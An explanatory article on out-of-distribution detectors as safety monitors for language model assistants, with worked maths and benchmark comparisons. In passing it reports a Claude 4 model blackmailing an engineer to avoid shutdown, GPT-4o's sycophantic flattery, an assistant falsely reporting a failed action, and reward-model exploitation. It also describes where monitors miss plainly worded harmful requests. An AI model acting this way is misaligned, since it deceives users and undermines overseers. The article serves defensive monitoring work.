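# Out-of-distribution detection as a safeguard for language model assistants: what it can flag and where it fails

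## What out-of-distribution detection is and why an assistant might need it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine learning system's training examples. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name to 2017. The methods overlap with those for anomaly, novelty and outlier detection. A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will label a photograph of a duck as one or the other, often with high confidence. An OOD detector is meant to flag the duck photograph as unlike the training examples.

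Developers of assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can check behaviour only on conversations that somebody collected or thought of, and users bring others. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes even the largest models as bounded by their training data and liable to be confidently wrong outside it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures how far a new prompt or response lies from the familiar ones and flags it if the distance is large. A flag means that the text is unfamiliar, not that it is harmful, and most of the trouble with these detectors comes from treating the two as the same.

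### How developers build an assistant, and what they leave unchecked

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Nobody has yet taught a base model how to treat a user, so there is no intended behaviour to check.

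The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue the same next-word training on carefully written questions and answers. Tülu 3 405B, a model that went through this stage and the later ones, answers Lambert's prompt in two sentences and stops. But the training only shapes replies to text that resembles the examples. When a prompt is unlike any of them, the model has to generalise, and it may do so well or badly.

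The third stage produces a preference model (or reward model), which scores responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic made an early one. Crowdworkers talked to an assistant, received two candidate responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The preference model learned from these choices to give any response a single number. Its training data therefore covered only what the crowdworkers happened to type about. For instance, the comparisons contained very little code because nobody had asked the crowdworkers to test the assistant on programming.

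Bai and colleagues also found that a preference model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons. This is an unusually hard test because the two goals partly conflict. The model still returned a score for every response, and nobody could tell from a score alone that it was worthless.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant generates responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that the harder developers optimise, the more the assistant may produce responses unlike the ones people labelled. Bai and colleagues measured something like this by splitting their comparisons in half and training one preference model on each half. They used the first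 model to train an assistant and the second to check the results. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

Newer training methods also cover a limited range of situations. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation skips the preference model and adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons. The assistant still learns only from the situations those comparisons include. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems, but a mathematics checker cannot assess how the assistant talks to a distressed user.

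*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) links these gaps to a case in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, in a fictional scenario, to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training had consisted of chat without the tools that let a model act by itself, but the scenario involved tools. The team concluded that in situations safety training doesn't cover, the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining and continues the prompt like the start of a dramatic story. The preference model of the time was probably no better prepared, since using its scores to choose training examples for such dilemmas gave worse results than using a separate judge model. Anthropic has since widened the training and reports large improvements, though Kutasov and colleagues say they "can't enumerate" every scenario in which a model might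 misbehave. Testing has the same limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

### Distributions, and near and far

A distribution describes how likely each kind of text is to come from some source, such as the users of a particular product. Nobody can write one down for human conversation, so detectors use a sample instead. This sample is called the reference set, and it defines what the detector treats as familiar. Anything unlike the sample is out-of-distribution (OOD), which makes OOD a broad category. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example with training photographs of cats and dogs, in which a dog breed missing from the photographs counts as OOD, as do foxes and houses.

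A bank's assistant might have a reference set of English-language chats about cards and current accounts. A question about how to divide a mortgage after a divorce would be near OOD, meaning that it is close to the familiar data and easy to mistake for it. A request to find the bug in a page of Python would be far OOD, and even a crude detector should flag it. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents a software library for language classification, uses a finer scale that runs from sibling topics through other topics and other domains to computer-generated gibberish.

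Text can also be near OOD in style alone, such as a familiar question about a lost card typed in heavy slang. When *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) compared detectors on a shift of background style, some of the standard ones did worse than random guessing. Near cases matter most for safety because harmful requests often differ from harmless ones by only a few words.

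*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that what counts as unfamiliar should be judged against the data used after pretraining, because models acquire most of their safety behaviour at that stage. Judged against a modern model's pretraining data, almost nothing would be unfamiliar, since that data includes flattery, insecure code, Swahili and stories about machines that blackmail people. The Claude 4 case supports the paper's argument, because the blackmail plot was familiar as fiction and, on Anthropic's account, that familiarity was the problem.

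### Three places to put a detector

The first place to run a detector is on the user's prompt. Bai and colleagues tried this in 2022 as a way to reject strange or harmful requests, and they also suggested using it to keep a coding assistant from answering questions about anything except code. A detector here can stop a request before the assistant spends any compute on an answer, but it can't catch a bad answer to an ordinary question.

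To catch a change in the model's own behaviour, a detector has to check its responses. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes the company's admission that it had no deployment evaluations that tracked sycophancy. Nothing in the account suggests that users had begun to write unusual prompts, so a prompt detector would have had nothing to flag. A response detector might have caught the change if its reference set came from before the update. Feng and colleagues built some of their tests in this way, pairing familiar prompts with strange replies. One test set contains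 replies that try to control the user. It was inspired by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged a journalist to end his marriage in 2023.

A response detector can run while the response is still being generated, which makes it possible to stop a harmful answer partway through. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, ran theirs as often as every 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with less than 6% extra computation.

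The third place to use a detector is in training, when the preference model scores responses and no user is waiting. The detector looks for responses so unlike the labelled ones that their scores are unreliable. Such responses are a sign that the assistant has begun to exploit the preference model instead of improving. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) detects them with an outlier measure computed on the preference model's internal representation of each response.

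### The common recipe

Detectors are built in much the same way in all three places. The developer first gathers a reference set of texts. Ganguly and colleagues, for example, used about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of ordinary instructions and left out anything harmful. The developer then defines a score, *S(x)*, which is higher when a new text *x* is less familiar. The methods differ mainly in how they compute this score.

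Then the developer picks a threshold *t*. Feng and colleagues do this with safe, familiar conversations that played no part in building the detector, choosing *t* so that

P(*S(x)* > *t*) = 0.01

when *x* comes from those conversations. In words, 1% of ordinary safe traffic sets off the alarm. This step needs no harmful examples, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Finally something has to happen when a text scores above *t*: the system might block the response, for example, or send the conversation to the developer for review.

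### How a guard model differs

Most deployed safety filters work differently from OOD detectors. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and it gives the probability that a new conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues distinguish this check for safety from OOD detection, which checks whether an input resembles what the detector has seen before.

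Feng and colleagues illustrate OOD detection with a to-do-list assistant. In the training data, every function call (a command the assistant sends to other software) succeeds, and every such conversation is labeled "safe". Later a call fails, but the assistant still tells the user that "buy groceries" is on the list. The guard model has learned to treat function calls as safe, so it passes the conversation. The OOD detector has no error messages in its reference set, so it flags the conversation. Current methods perform much worse than this example suggests. On the test set for this kind of deception, the best method Feng and colleagues tried with the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 caught 2.7% of cases.

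Ganguly and colleagues argue that defenders should describe what is safe and distrust the rest, because a catalogue of harms needs constant additions and an attacker needs only one trick that isn't in it. They also say that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, because they have to depart from natural language to work. This fits attacks that rely on ciphers or peculiar formatting, but a plain-English request for help with something cruel doesn't depart from natural language.

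### Measuring a detector

The ten conversations below, with invented scores, are enough to define the usual measures. The reference set consists of everyday chats in English.

| Conversation | Harmful? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for burglary advice, written in a cipher | Yes | 94 |
| Request for a bread recipe, in Swahili | No | 88 |
| Reply that urges a user to leave their spouse | Yes | 81 |
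| Long role-play designed to extract a phishing email | Yes | 67 |
| Question about medieval salt taxes | No | 59 |
| Help with a crochet pattern full of abbreviations | No | 45 |
| Plain request for help reading a partner's messages in secret | Yes | 38 |
| Help with a cover letter | No | 30 |
| Request for a pasta sauce | No | 22 |
| Question about the capital of France | No | 12 |

With a threshold of 60, the detector flags four conversations. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here one of six, or about 17%. Both rates change with the threshold, and the false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the tester included. If the tester had left out the Swahili recipe, the same detector would have a false positive rate of zero.

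AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Four harmful and six harmless cases make 24 pairs. The cipher request scores higher than all six harmless cases, the role-play and the reply about the spouse each score higher than five, and the request about the partner's messages scores higher than three. The harmful case therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

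FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful cases. With only four harmful cases, the detector has to catch all of them, so the threshold must drop below 38. The detector then also flags the Swahili recipe, the salt taxes and the crochet pattern, which makes FPR@95 three in six, or 50%. Catching the one harmful conversation in ordinary language triples the false alarms. A single case like this has less effect on AUROC, which is an average, so it helps to have both numbers.

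### Familiar or unfamiliar, safe or unsafe

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar** | Help with a cover letter | Plain request for help reading a partner's messages in secret |
| **Unfamiliar** | Request for a bread recipe, in Swahili | Request for burglary advice, written in a cipher |

An OOD detector can separate the top row from the bottom row, but not the left column from the right. It can distinguish the cover letter from the cipher, and this comparison makes these detectors look good. Within a row, however, its scores reflect only how odd each text is.

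A guard model can handle the cases in the top row. Feng and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 that caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind in its training data. The cases in the bottom row are harder. Feng and colleagues also translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and the guard model alone flagged none of them. When they added an OOD detector based on distances between the model's internal activations, the monitor flagged 98.4%.

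## Measuring distance inside the model

The detector in that Swahili test measured the Mahalanobis distance between a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it reads. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Such a list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and texts that the model processes in similar ways tend to give points that are close together. A detector can therefore measure how far a new text's point is from those of familiar texts.

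Bai and colleagues brought the idea to assistants in April 2022, in a paper on Anthropic's early assistant. Most of the paper is about training, but section 5.4 and appendix B.9 describe an experiment by co-author Stanislav Fort, who tried to reject harmful requests using only helpful ones as the reference set.

### The 2022 experiment

The team built the detector from some of the helpfulness conversations they had collected to train their preference model. They then tested whether it scored unseen prompts from the harmlessness collection, such as requests for help with a bank robbery, higher than unseen prompts from the helpfulness collection.

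Because nothing in the detector describes harm, it could in principle also filter other kinds of unwanted prompt. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is the method's main advantage.

They don't say which kind of model supplied the activations, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know. The team had pretrained language models, preference models and finished assistants, in sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the appendix mentions only a "language model" that stayed frozen. They also don't say which token's activations they used. The choice of model can change the result. Feng and colleagues found that the same distance worked better on the activations of a trained guard model than on those of a pretrained model.

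### From activations to a score

The method starts by running *n* helpful prompts through the model and recording one activation vector for each, v₁ to vₙ, at a chosen layer. The mean of these vectors is the centre of the cloud:

μ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape. It records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair of activations rises and falls together:

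Σ = [(v₁ − μ)(v₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (vₙ − μ)(vₙ − μ)ᵀ] / n

The score of a new prompt with activation vector x is then

*S(x)* = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Strictly speaking this is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but squaring doesn't change the order of the scores.

Two activations are enough to show what the formula does. Suppose that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. When one is high, the other is nearly always high too, so the familiar prompts form a thin ellipse along the diagonal. For a prompt at the point (a, b), the formula becomes

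*S* = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

The point (2, 2) scores 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2. The point (1, −1) scores 3.8 / 0.19, which is 20, even though its straight-line distance from the centre is only half as large. It scores higher because one activation is high while the other is low, a combination that familiar prompts almost never produce.

We can also get these numbers by measuring along the axes of the ellipse and dividing each squared distance by the variance in that direction. The cloud has a variance of 1.9 along its length and 0.1 across its width. The point (2, 2) has a squared distance of 8 from the center, all of it lengthwise, and 8 / 1.9 is about 4.2. The point (1, −1) has a squared distance of only 2, all of it widthwise, but 2 / 0.1 is 20. A small step in a direction where familiar prompts hardly vary can therefore count for more than a large step in a direction where they vary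 a lot.

The method comes from image recognition. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to networks that sort photographs into classes. They gave each class its own mean but used one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored a new picture by its distance to the nearest class. In one test, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, their method detected 90.9% of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

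Lee and colleagues justified the formula by assuming that all classes form clouds of the same shape. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, thought this implausible and looked for another reason why the formula works. They took a network with 512 final activations and ranked the directions in that space by how much familiar pictures varied along them. The top nine directions were enough to classify pictures with 94.1% accuracy, as good as all 512. The other 503 gave only 20.5% accuracy, but they were better than the top nine at detecting pictures of house numbers, which the network had not trained on. Their AUROC was 0.94, the same as for the full set, compared with 0.88 for the top nine.

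This fits the two-dimensional example, since most of the signal was in the directions where familiar pictures barely vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried ignoring the classes and fitting one cloud to all the data, and detection was almost as good. That simpler version has the same formula Bai and colleagues started from.

By then, researchers had also applied Mahalanobis distance to text. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) reports that it was much better than ordinary straight-line distance at finding requests outside a dialogue system's scope. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) used only familiar text without labels, which is also all that a collection of helpful prompts provides.

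The formula requires estimating and inverting a covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 activations. The matrix has no inverse unless the reference set contains more than 4,096 texts, so a developer with a few hundred examples has to simplify it.

### Subtracting a simpler distance

Bai and colleagues didn't stop at the standard score. They computed a second covariance matrix, Σ_diag, which keeps each activation's variance and sets every correlation to zero. They then subtracted the distance under this matrix:

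*S_rel(x)* = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

They called this the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. In the two-dimensional example, both variances are 1, so the subtracted term is a² + b².

| Point | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis score | Score without correlations | Relative score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 8 | −3.8 |
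| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 105.3 | 200 | −94.7 |

The subtraction removes the effect of activations that are unusual individually and leaves the effect of broken correlations between them. If long prompts push many activations up together, a very long but harmless prompt would look extreme on each activation separately, and the subtraction would cancel much of that. The relative score averages exactly zero over the reference set, because both distances average to the number of dimensions.

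Bai and colleagues found that the relative score beat the standard one at every layer of every model they tested, but they don't explain why. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), whose paper *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* inspired them, did offer an explanation, but for pictures. They used two sets of photographs with similar content, one as the familiar data and one as the outliers. The outliers stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, the familiar and unfamiliar pictures were about equally far from the centre, and there were so many of these directions that together they masked the difference.

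To fix this, they subtracted each picture's distance to a background cloud fitted to all the familiar data, regardless of class. This nearly cancelled the effect of the uninformative directions, and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81. The gain was larger for text requests to a dialogue system, where AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.92 using activations from the pretrained language model BERT. But after they trained BERT further on the familiar requests, AUROC reached about 0.98 with or without the subtraction, so the subtraction may matter less when the activations already suit the task.

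This remedy requires more than one class, because with only one, the class cloud and the background cloud are identical and every prompt scores zero. Helpful prompts don't fall into natural classes, so Bai and colleagues used a version of the same cloud that ignores correlations as a stand-in for the background.

However, the simplified version works differently from the original. If every activation has a variance of 1, the relative score multiplies the squared distance in each direction by (1/λ − 1), where λ is the cloud's variance in that direction. In the example, the multiplier is 9 across the ellipse and about −0.47 along it. Distance in low-variance directions keeps most of its weight, while distance in high-variance directions makes a prompt seem more familiar. Ren and colleagues wanted nearly the opposite, since their signal was in the high-variance directions. The simplified version's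 success therefore fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's account better, and suggests that harmful prompts differ from helpful ones mainly by breaking patterns that helpful prompts rarely break.

The negative multiplier also makes the score miss some distant points, as the last row of the table shows. The point (10, 10) is far outside the cloud, yet its relative score of −94.7 makes it look more familiar than the centre. A developer who uses this score should probably also set a separate limit on the plain distance.

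Both relative scores have a reading in terms of probability. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, write Ren and colleagues' score as a comparison of how well two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions fit a point. The same algebra works for the simplified score:

*S_rel(x)* = 2 log [p_diag(x) / p_full(x)] + constant

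Here p_full is the Gaussian with correlations and p_diag is the one without them. A prompt scores high when p_diag fits it unusually well compared with p_full.

On OpenOOD, a standard set of image tests, the plain and relative distances perform best for vision transformers, a common type of network. Linderman and colleagues also point out that no method is best on every dataset and that results depend on which network supplies the activations. They found that real classes form clouds of noticeably different shapes, a difference the usual formulas ignore. The simplification is even cruder for an assistant, because one ellipse has to cover recipes, cover letters and questions about salt taxes. A strange prompt could fall in a gap between these groups and still lie close to the overall centre. Scores based on a prompt's nearest neighbours don't assume that the data form an ellipse.

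### Results without harmful examples

Detection improved with model size, and the middle layers worked best in the large models. The highest AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle of the 52-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers.

An AUROC of 0.85 is well above chance but much too low for a usable filter. If the scores of helpful and harmful prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of helpful prompts would catch only about 20% of harmful ones. This is a rough guide, since real scores won't follow the curves exactly.

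Bai and colleagues say the method is worse at separating these harmful prompts from helpful ones than a method aimed at harm. They list this "clear lower performance on this specific task in particular" as its disadvantage. In return, the detector should respond to anything unlike the helpful data. But the experiment tested only one kind of such data, so it doesn't establish this broader benefit.

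The 0.85 figure may be a little generous, for two reasons. First, the two collections came from different tasks, and people trying to trick an assistant probably write differently from people who want its help, even when their requests are harmless. Some of the separation may come from those differences. Second, 0.85 is the best result across all layers and model sizes, and a developer with no harmful prompts to test on would have to guess which layer is best.

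### What ten harmful prompts add

The obvious next step was to give the detector a few harmful prompts, a method called outlier exposure. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) had shown in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the method can work with very few examples. They used a vision transformer and the same two sets of photographs as Ren and colleagues. Without any outliers, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.96, about the same as the researchers achieved when sorting the pictures by eye. With one picture from each of the ten unfamiliar classes, AUROC rose to 0.987, and with ten from each it rose to 0.995.

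Those results came from a network that the team had first fine-tuned on the familiar classes. Without that step, one picture per class gave only 0.887. A few examples help most when the activations already form distinct groups.

Bai and colleagues followed the same procedure with prompts. They froze the language model and trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. Helpful training prompts had the label 0 and harmful ones the label 1. To keep the helpful prompts from dominating the training, they duplicated the harmful ones until the two groups were equal in size. They used the classifier's output for label 1 as the OOD score.

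| Model | Harmful prompts used in building the detector | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52 billion parameters | None | about 0.85 |
| 52 billion parameters | 10 | 0.94 |
| 13 million parameters | 10 | 0.86 |

Exposure to ten harmful prompts cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 15% to 6%. It also brought the smallest model up to the level that the largest, 4,000 times bigger, had reached without exposure. Bai and colleagues conclude that the gains from exposure are very significant compared with those from model size alone.

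This is probably because even the small model's activations contained most of the information needed to tell the two collections apart. The distance score couldn't use that information well because, after adjusting for the shape of the helpful data, it counts every departure from that data equally. Ten examples were enough to show which departures mattered. With the same number of examples, though, the largest model still did much better than the smallest.

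The practical lesson for developers is to collect a few harmful examples before paying for a larger model. But the ten prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that ten requests about robbery would help a detector catch a request about poison, let alone an assistant that has begun to lie about failed function calls. Exposure to harmful examples improves detection of whatever they represent, but the method loses some of the independence from known harms that made it attractive.

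Later work suggests that labels may matter less for newer models. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) built a distance detector from 200 ordinary examples and no harmful ones. A detector trained on labelled attacks did better, by an average of 0.16 AUROC on Llama 3 8B but only 0.03 on the larger Qwen2.5 14B.

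Min and colleagues also tested plainly harmful requests that used no trick to get past the assistant's training. With a threshold meant to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, their detector flagged 27% of these requests on Llama 3 8B and 92% on Qwen2.5 14B. The models come from different families, so size may not fully explain the difference. The harmful requests also came from a separate test set, and as in 2022, they may have differed from the ordinary examples in style as well as content.

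### Which layer to use

The middle layers worked best for Bai and colleagues' large models, but this isn't a general rule. Lee and colleagues had found that earlier layers of an image network often detected outliers better than the last one. They computed a distance at every layer and combined these distances in a weighted sum, using validation examples to choose the weights. Layers that didn't help detect outliers got weights near zero.

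Min and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence that the best depth also depends on the threat. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around an assistant's safety training) stood out most in the early layers. Prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document or email the assistant processes) stood out in the middle. Backdoors (behaviours planted in a model during training and set off by a particular trigger) stood out in the later half of the network, at a depth that varied between models.

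Their detector therefore uses every layer. It takes the activations for the last token of the prompt and computes how they change from each layer to the next. For each activation, it measures how far this change is from its usual value and divides by the usual spread. This amounts to a Mahalanobis distance without correlations, and leaving out the correlations is why 200 examples are enough despite the thousands of activations per layer. The result is one score per layer, a few dozen in all, and the detector combines these with a second Mahalanobis distance that does include correlations. For this last step the team used shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls a noisy covariance matrix towards a simpler one.

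The detector caught 92% to 100% of jailbreaks of one well-known type, in which the user tells the assistant to play a character without rules. It also caught every prompt injection that consisted of ordinary text. Its false positive rate in the backdoor tests was 12% to 16%, far too high for a product that blocks whatever it flags. It's still a reasonable option when there are no harmful examples to guide the choice of layer, because it doesn't require choosing one.

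### When unsafe prompts have labels too

If a developer has plenty of labelled harmful prompts, the same distance can serve as a safety classifier. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) built one, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*. At each layer, it stores the mean activations of safe prompts and of unsafe prompts, along with a shared covariance matrix. It measures a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each mean and converts the two distances into a probability that the prompt is unsafe. A weighted sum across layers gives the final answer. Training penalises large weights in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero, so only the most useful layers remain.

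These layers were mostly in the middle for Mistral 7B and at the end for OLMo 2 7B. A small set of layers gave better results than either a single layer or all the layers together.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared methods on eight collections of safe and unsafe prompts using the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful). MLPM on OLMo 2 averaged 90.2 out of 100, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, the best guard model tested, and 79.6 for Llama Guard 3. MLPM flagged only about 1% of benign prompts. It adds almost no computation because the assistant computes the activations anyway. About 1,000 labelled examples were enough for competitive results.

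Much of the gain comes from the choice of distance measure. With only the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance gave an F1 score of 77.2 and Mahalanobis distance gave 86.3. Using more layers raised the score to 88.3.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested which kind of model should supply the activations, a detail missing from the 2022 paper. Pretrained models did well on prompts like those in the training data but lost more accuracy on other collections than instruction-tuned models did. Feng and colleagues likewise preferred a guard model's activations to a pretrained model's. Training a model to handle requests safely probably makes safe and unsafe requests easier to tell apart by its activations.

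MLPM is no longer an OOD detector, though, because it compares two distances and ignores how large they are. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the safe centre is at (0, 0) and the unsafe centre is at (1, −1), with the same covariance as before. A new prompt at (−3, 3) has a squared distance of 180 from the safe centre and 320 from the unsafe one. It resembles neither group, and a plain Mahalanobis detector would flag it, since the average squared distance for familiar prompts is 2. A classifier like MLPM passes it as safe because it is closer to the safe centre.

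The linear classifier that Bai and colleagues trained with ten harmful prompts has the same weakness. It also divides the space in two, so it can classify a prompt unlike anything in either group as safe. *TrajGuard* (2026), which checks activations as the assistant writes its response, likewise fits one cloud to benign examples and another to malicious ones.

MLPM held up better than similar methods when Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained it on one collection and tested it on others. But all of these collections were made to test for harmful prompts, so the result shows that MLPM can recognise new examples of harm. It leaves open how MLPM handles prompts unlike both the safe and the unsafe examples, which are the prompts an OOD detector is meant to catch.

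## Comparing an input with its nearest safe examples

To catch strange prompts that fall in the gaps between familiar groups, a developer can compare each new prompt with individual safe examples instead of with the centre of the whole collection. Ganguly and colleagues do this in *Trust The Typical* with a detector called T3, which needs no harmful examples. Its results range from nearly perfect on offensive social media posts to little better than guessing on plainly worded harmful questions.

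### From a prompt to twelve numbers

T3 passes each prompt through three separate embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and doesn't use the assistant's internal state. Each model turns the whole text into a single vector, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together.

The paper's main text lists three sources for the roughly 40,000 reference prompts: Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, all public collections of instructions and conversations. An appendix adds a fourth, hh-rlhf, a set of preference comparisons published by Anthropic.

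Around each reference prompt, T3 draws a ball just big enough to reach the prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around each new prompt, but this one reaches to the k-th nearest neighbour among the *other new prompts*. Four measures describe how the two sets of balls overlap:

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt is inside at least one reference ball, and 0 if it isn't.
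- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference prompt is inside that ball, and 0 if none is.

(Precision and recall have different meanings when they describe a classifier's accuracy.) The measures come from research on image generators. Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) adapted them in *Forte* to detect unusual pictures, and T3 is the version for text.

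For a small example, suppose that an embedding is just a position on a line and that k is 1. The reference set has two recipe requests at 0 and 1, and two requests for help with job applications at 7 and 8. Each is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so the reference balls cover the line from −1 to 2 and from 6 to 9. Four new prompts arrive together:

| New prompt | Position | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
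| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soup recipe | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Interview question | 7.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Burglary request in a cipher | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second burglary request in the same cipher | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The soup recipe is inside two of the four reference balls, which gives it a density of 0.5. Its nearest neighbour among the new prompts is the interview question, 6.7 away, and a ball of that radius around the recipe contains three of the four reference prompts. The cipher requests are close to each other and far from everything else, so their balls are small and contain no reference prompts.

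A prompt at 4 would show the advantage over a single ellipse. Its Mahalanobis distance is zero because it is at the centre of the reference set, but it lies outside every reference ball, so its precision and density are both 0.

With three embedding models, each prompt gets twelve numbers. To learn which values are normal, T3 splits the reference set in half and treats one half as new prompts. It then fits a one-class model, which is trained on only one kind of example (here, safe prompts), to the twelve numbers from each prompt in that half. Ganguly and colleagues tried a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples, and a Gaussian mixture model, which describes them as a sum of bell-shaped distributions and gives high scores to improbable combinations of values.

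Ganguly and colleagues also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids shaped by each prompt's neighbours, which amounts to a local Mahalanobis distance. The ellipsoids became so elongated that detection fell almost to chance.

### Are harmful prompts always unusual?

The argument for T3 uses typicality, an idea from information theory. Suppose you flip a coin a thousand times, and each flip has a 90% chance of landing heads. The most probable sequence is a thousand heads, but you will almost always get a sequence with around 900. Those sequences form the typical set. Safe prompts show a similar pattern. When Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 Alpaca prompts, most lay in a thin shell at about the same distance from the average, with hardly any near the average. They believe harmful prompts have to depart from ordinary language, so they expect such prompts to fall outside the region that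 safe prompts occupy.

The shell describes only safe prompts, and neither it nor the paper's theorems show where the harmful ones are. The theorems show that the average values of some of the measures shift when new prompts come from a different distribution than the reference prompts, but a collection of harmless prompts about an unfamiliar subject would shift them too. And an average over many prompts can't determine whether one prompt is harmful if it's in a region where safe and harmful requests are both common. The plain request for help reading a partner's messages in secret is probably in such a region.

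The test results look largely consistent with this objection. The table shows the range of results across T3's two one-class models, alongside results for DuoGuard, a small guard model trained on data labelled for harm.

| Harmful test set | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR@95 | DuoGuard AUROC | DuoGuard FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 2.0–2.5% | 0.83 | 75.2% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.99 | 3.5–3.7% | 0.89 | 61.7% |
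| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% | 0.82 | 93% |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreak tests) | 0.76–0.86 | 45–54% | 0.68 | 99% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.76–0.81 | 59–67% | 0.80 | 96% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.61–0.73 | 78–88% | 0.85 | 81% |
| XSTest (short, plain questions) | 0.58–0.68 | 81–88% | 0.84 | 78% |

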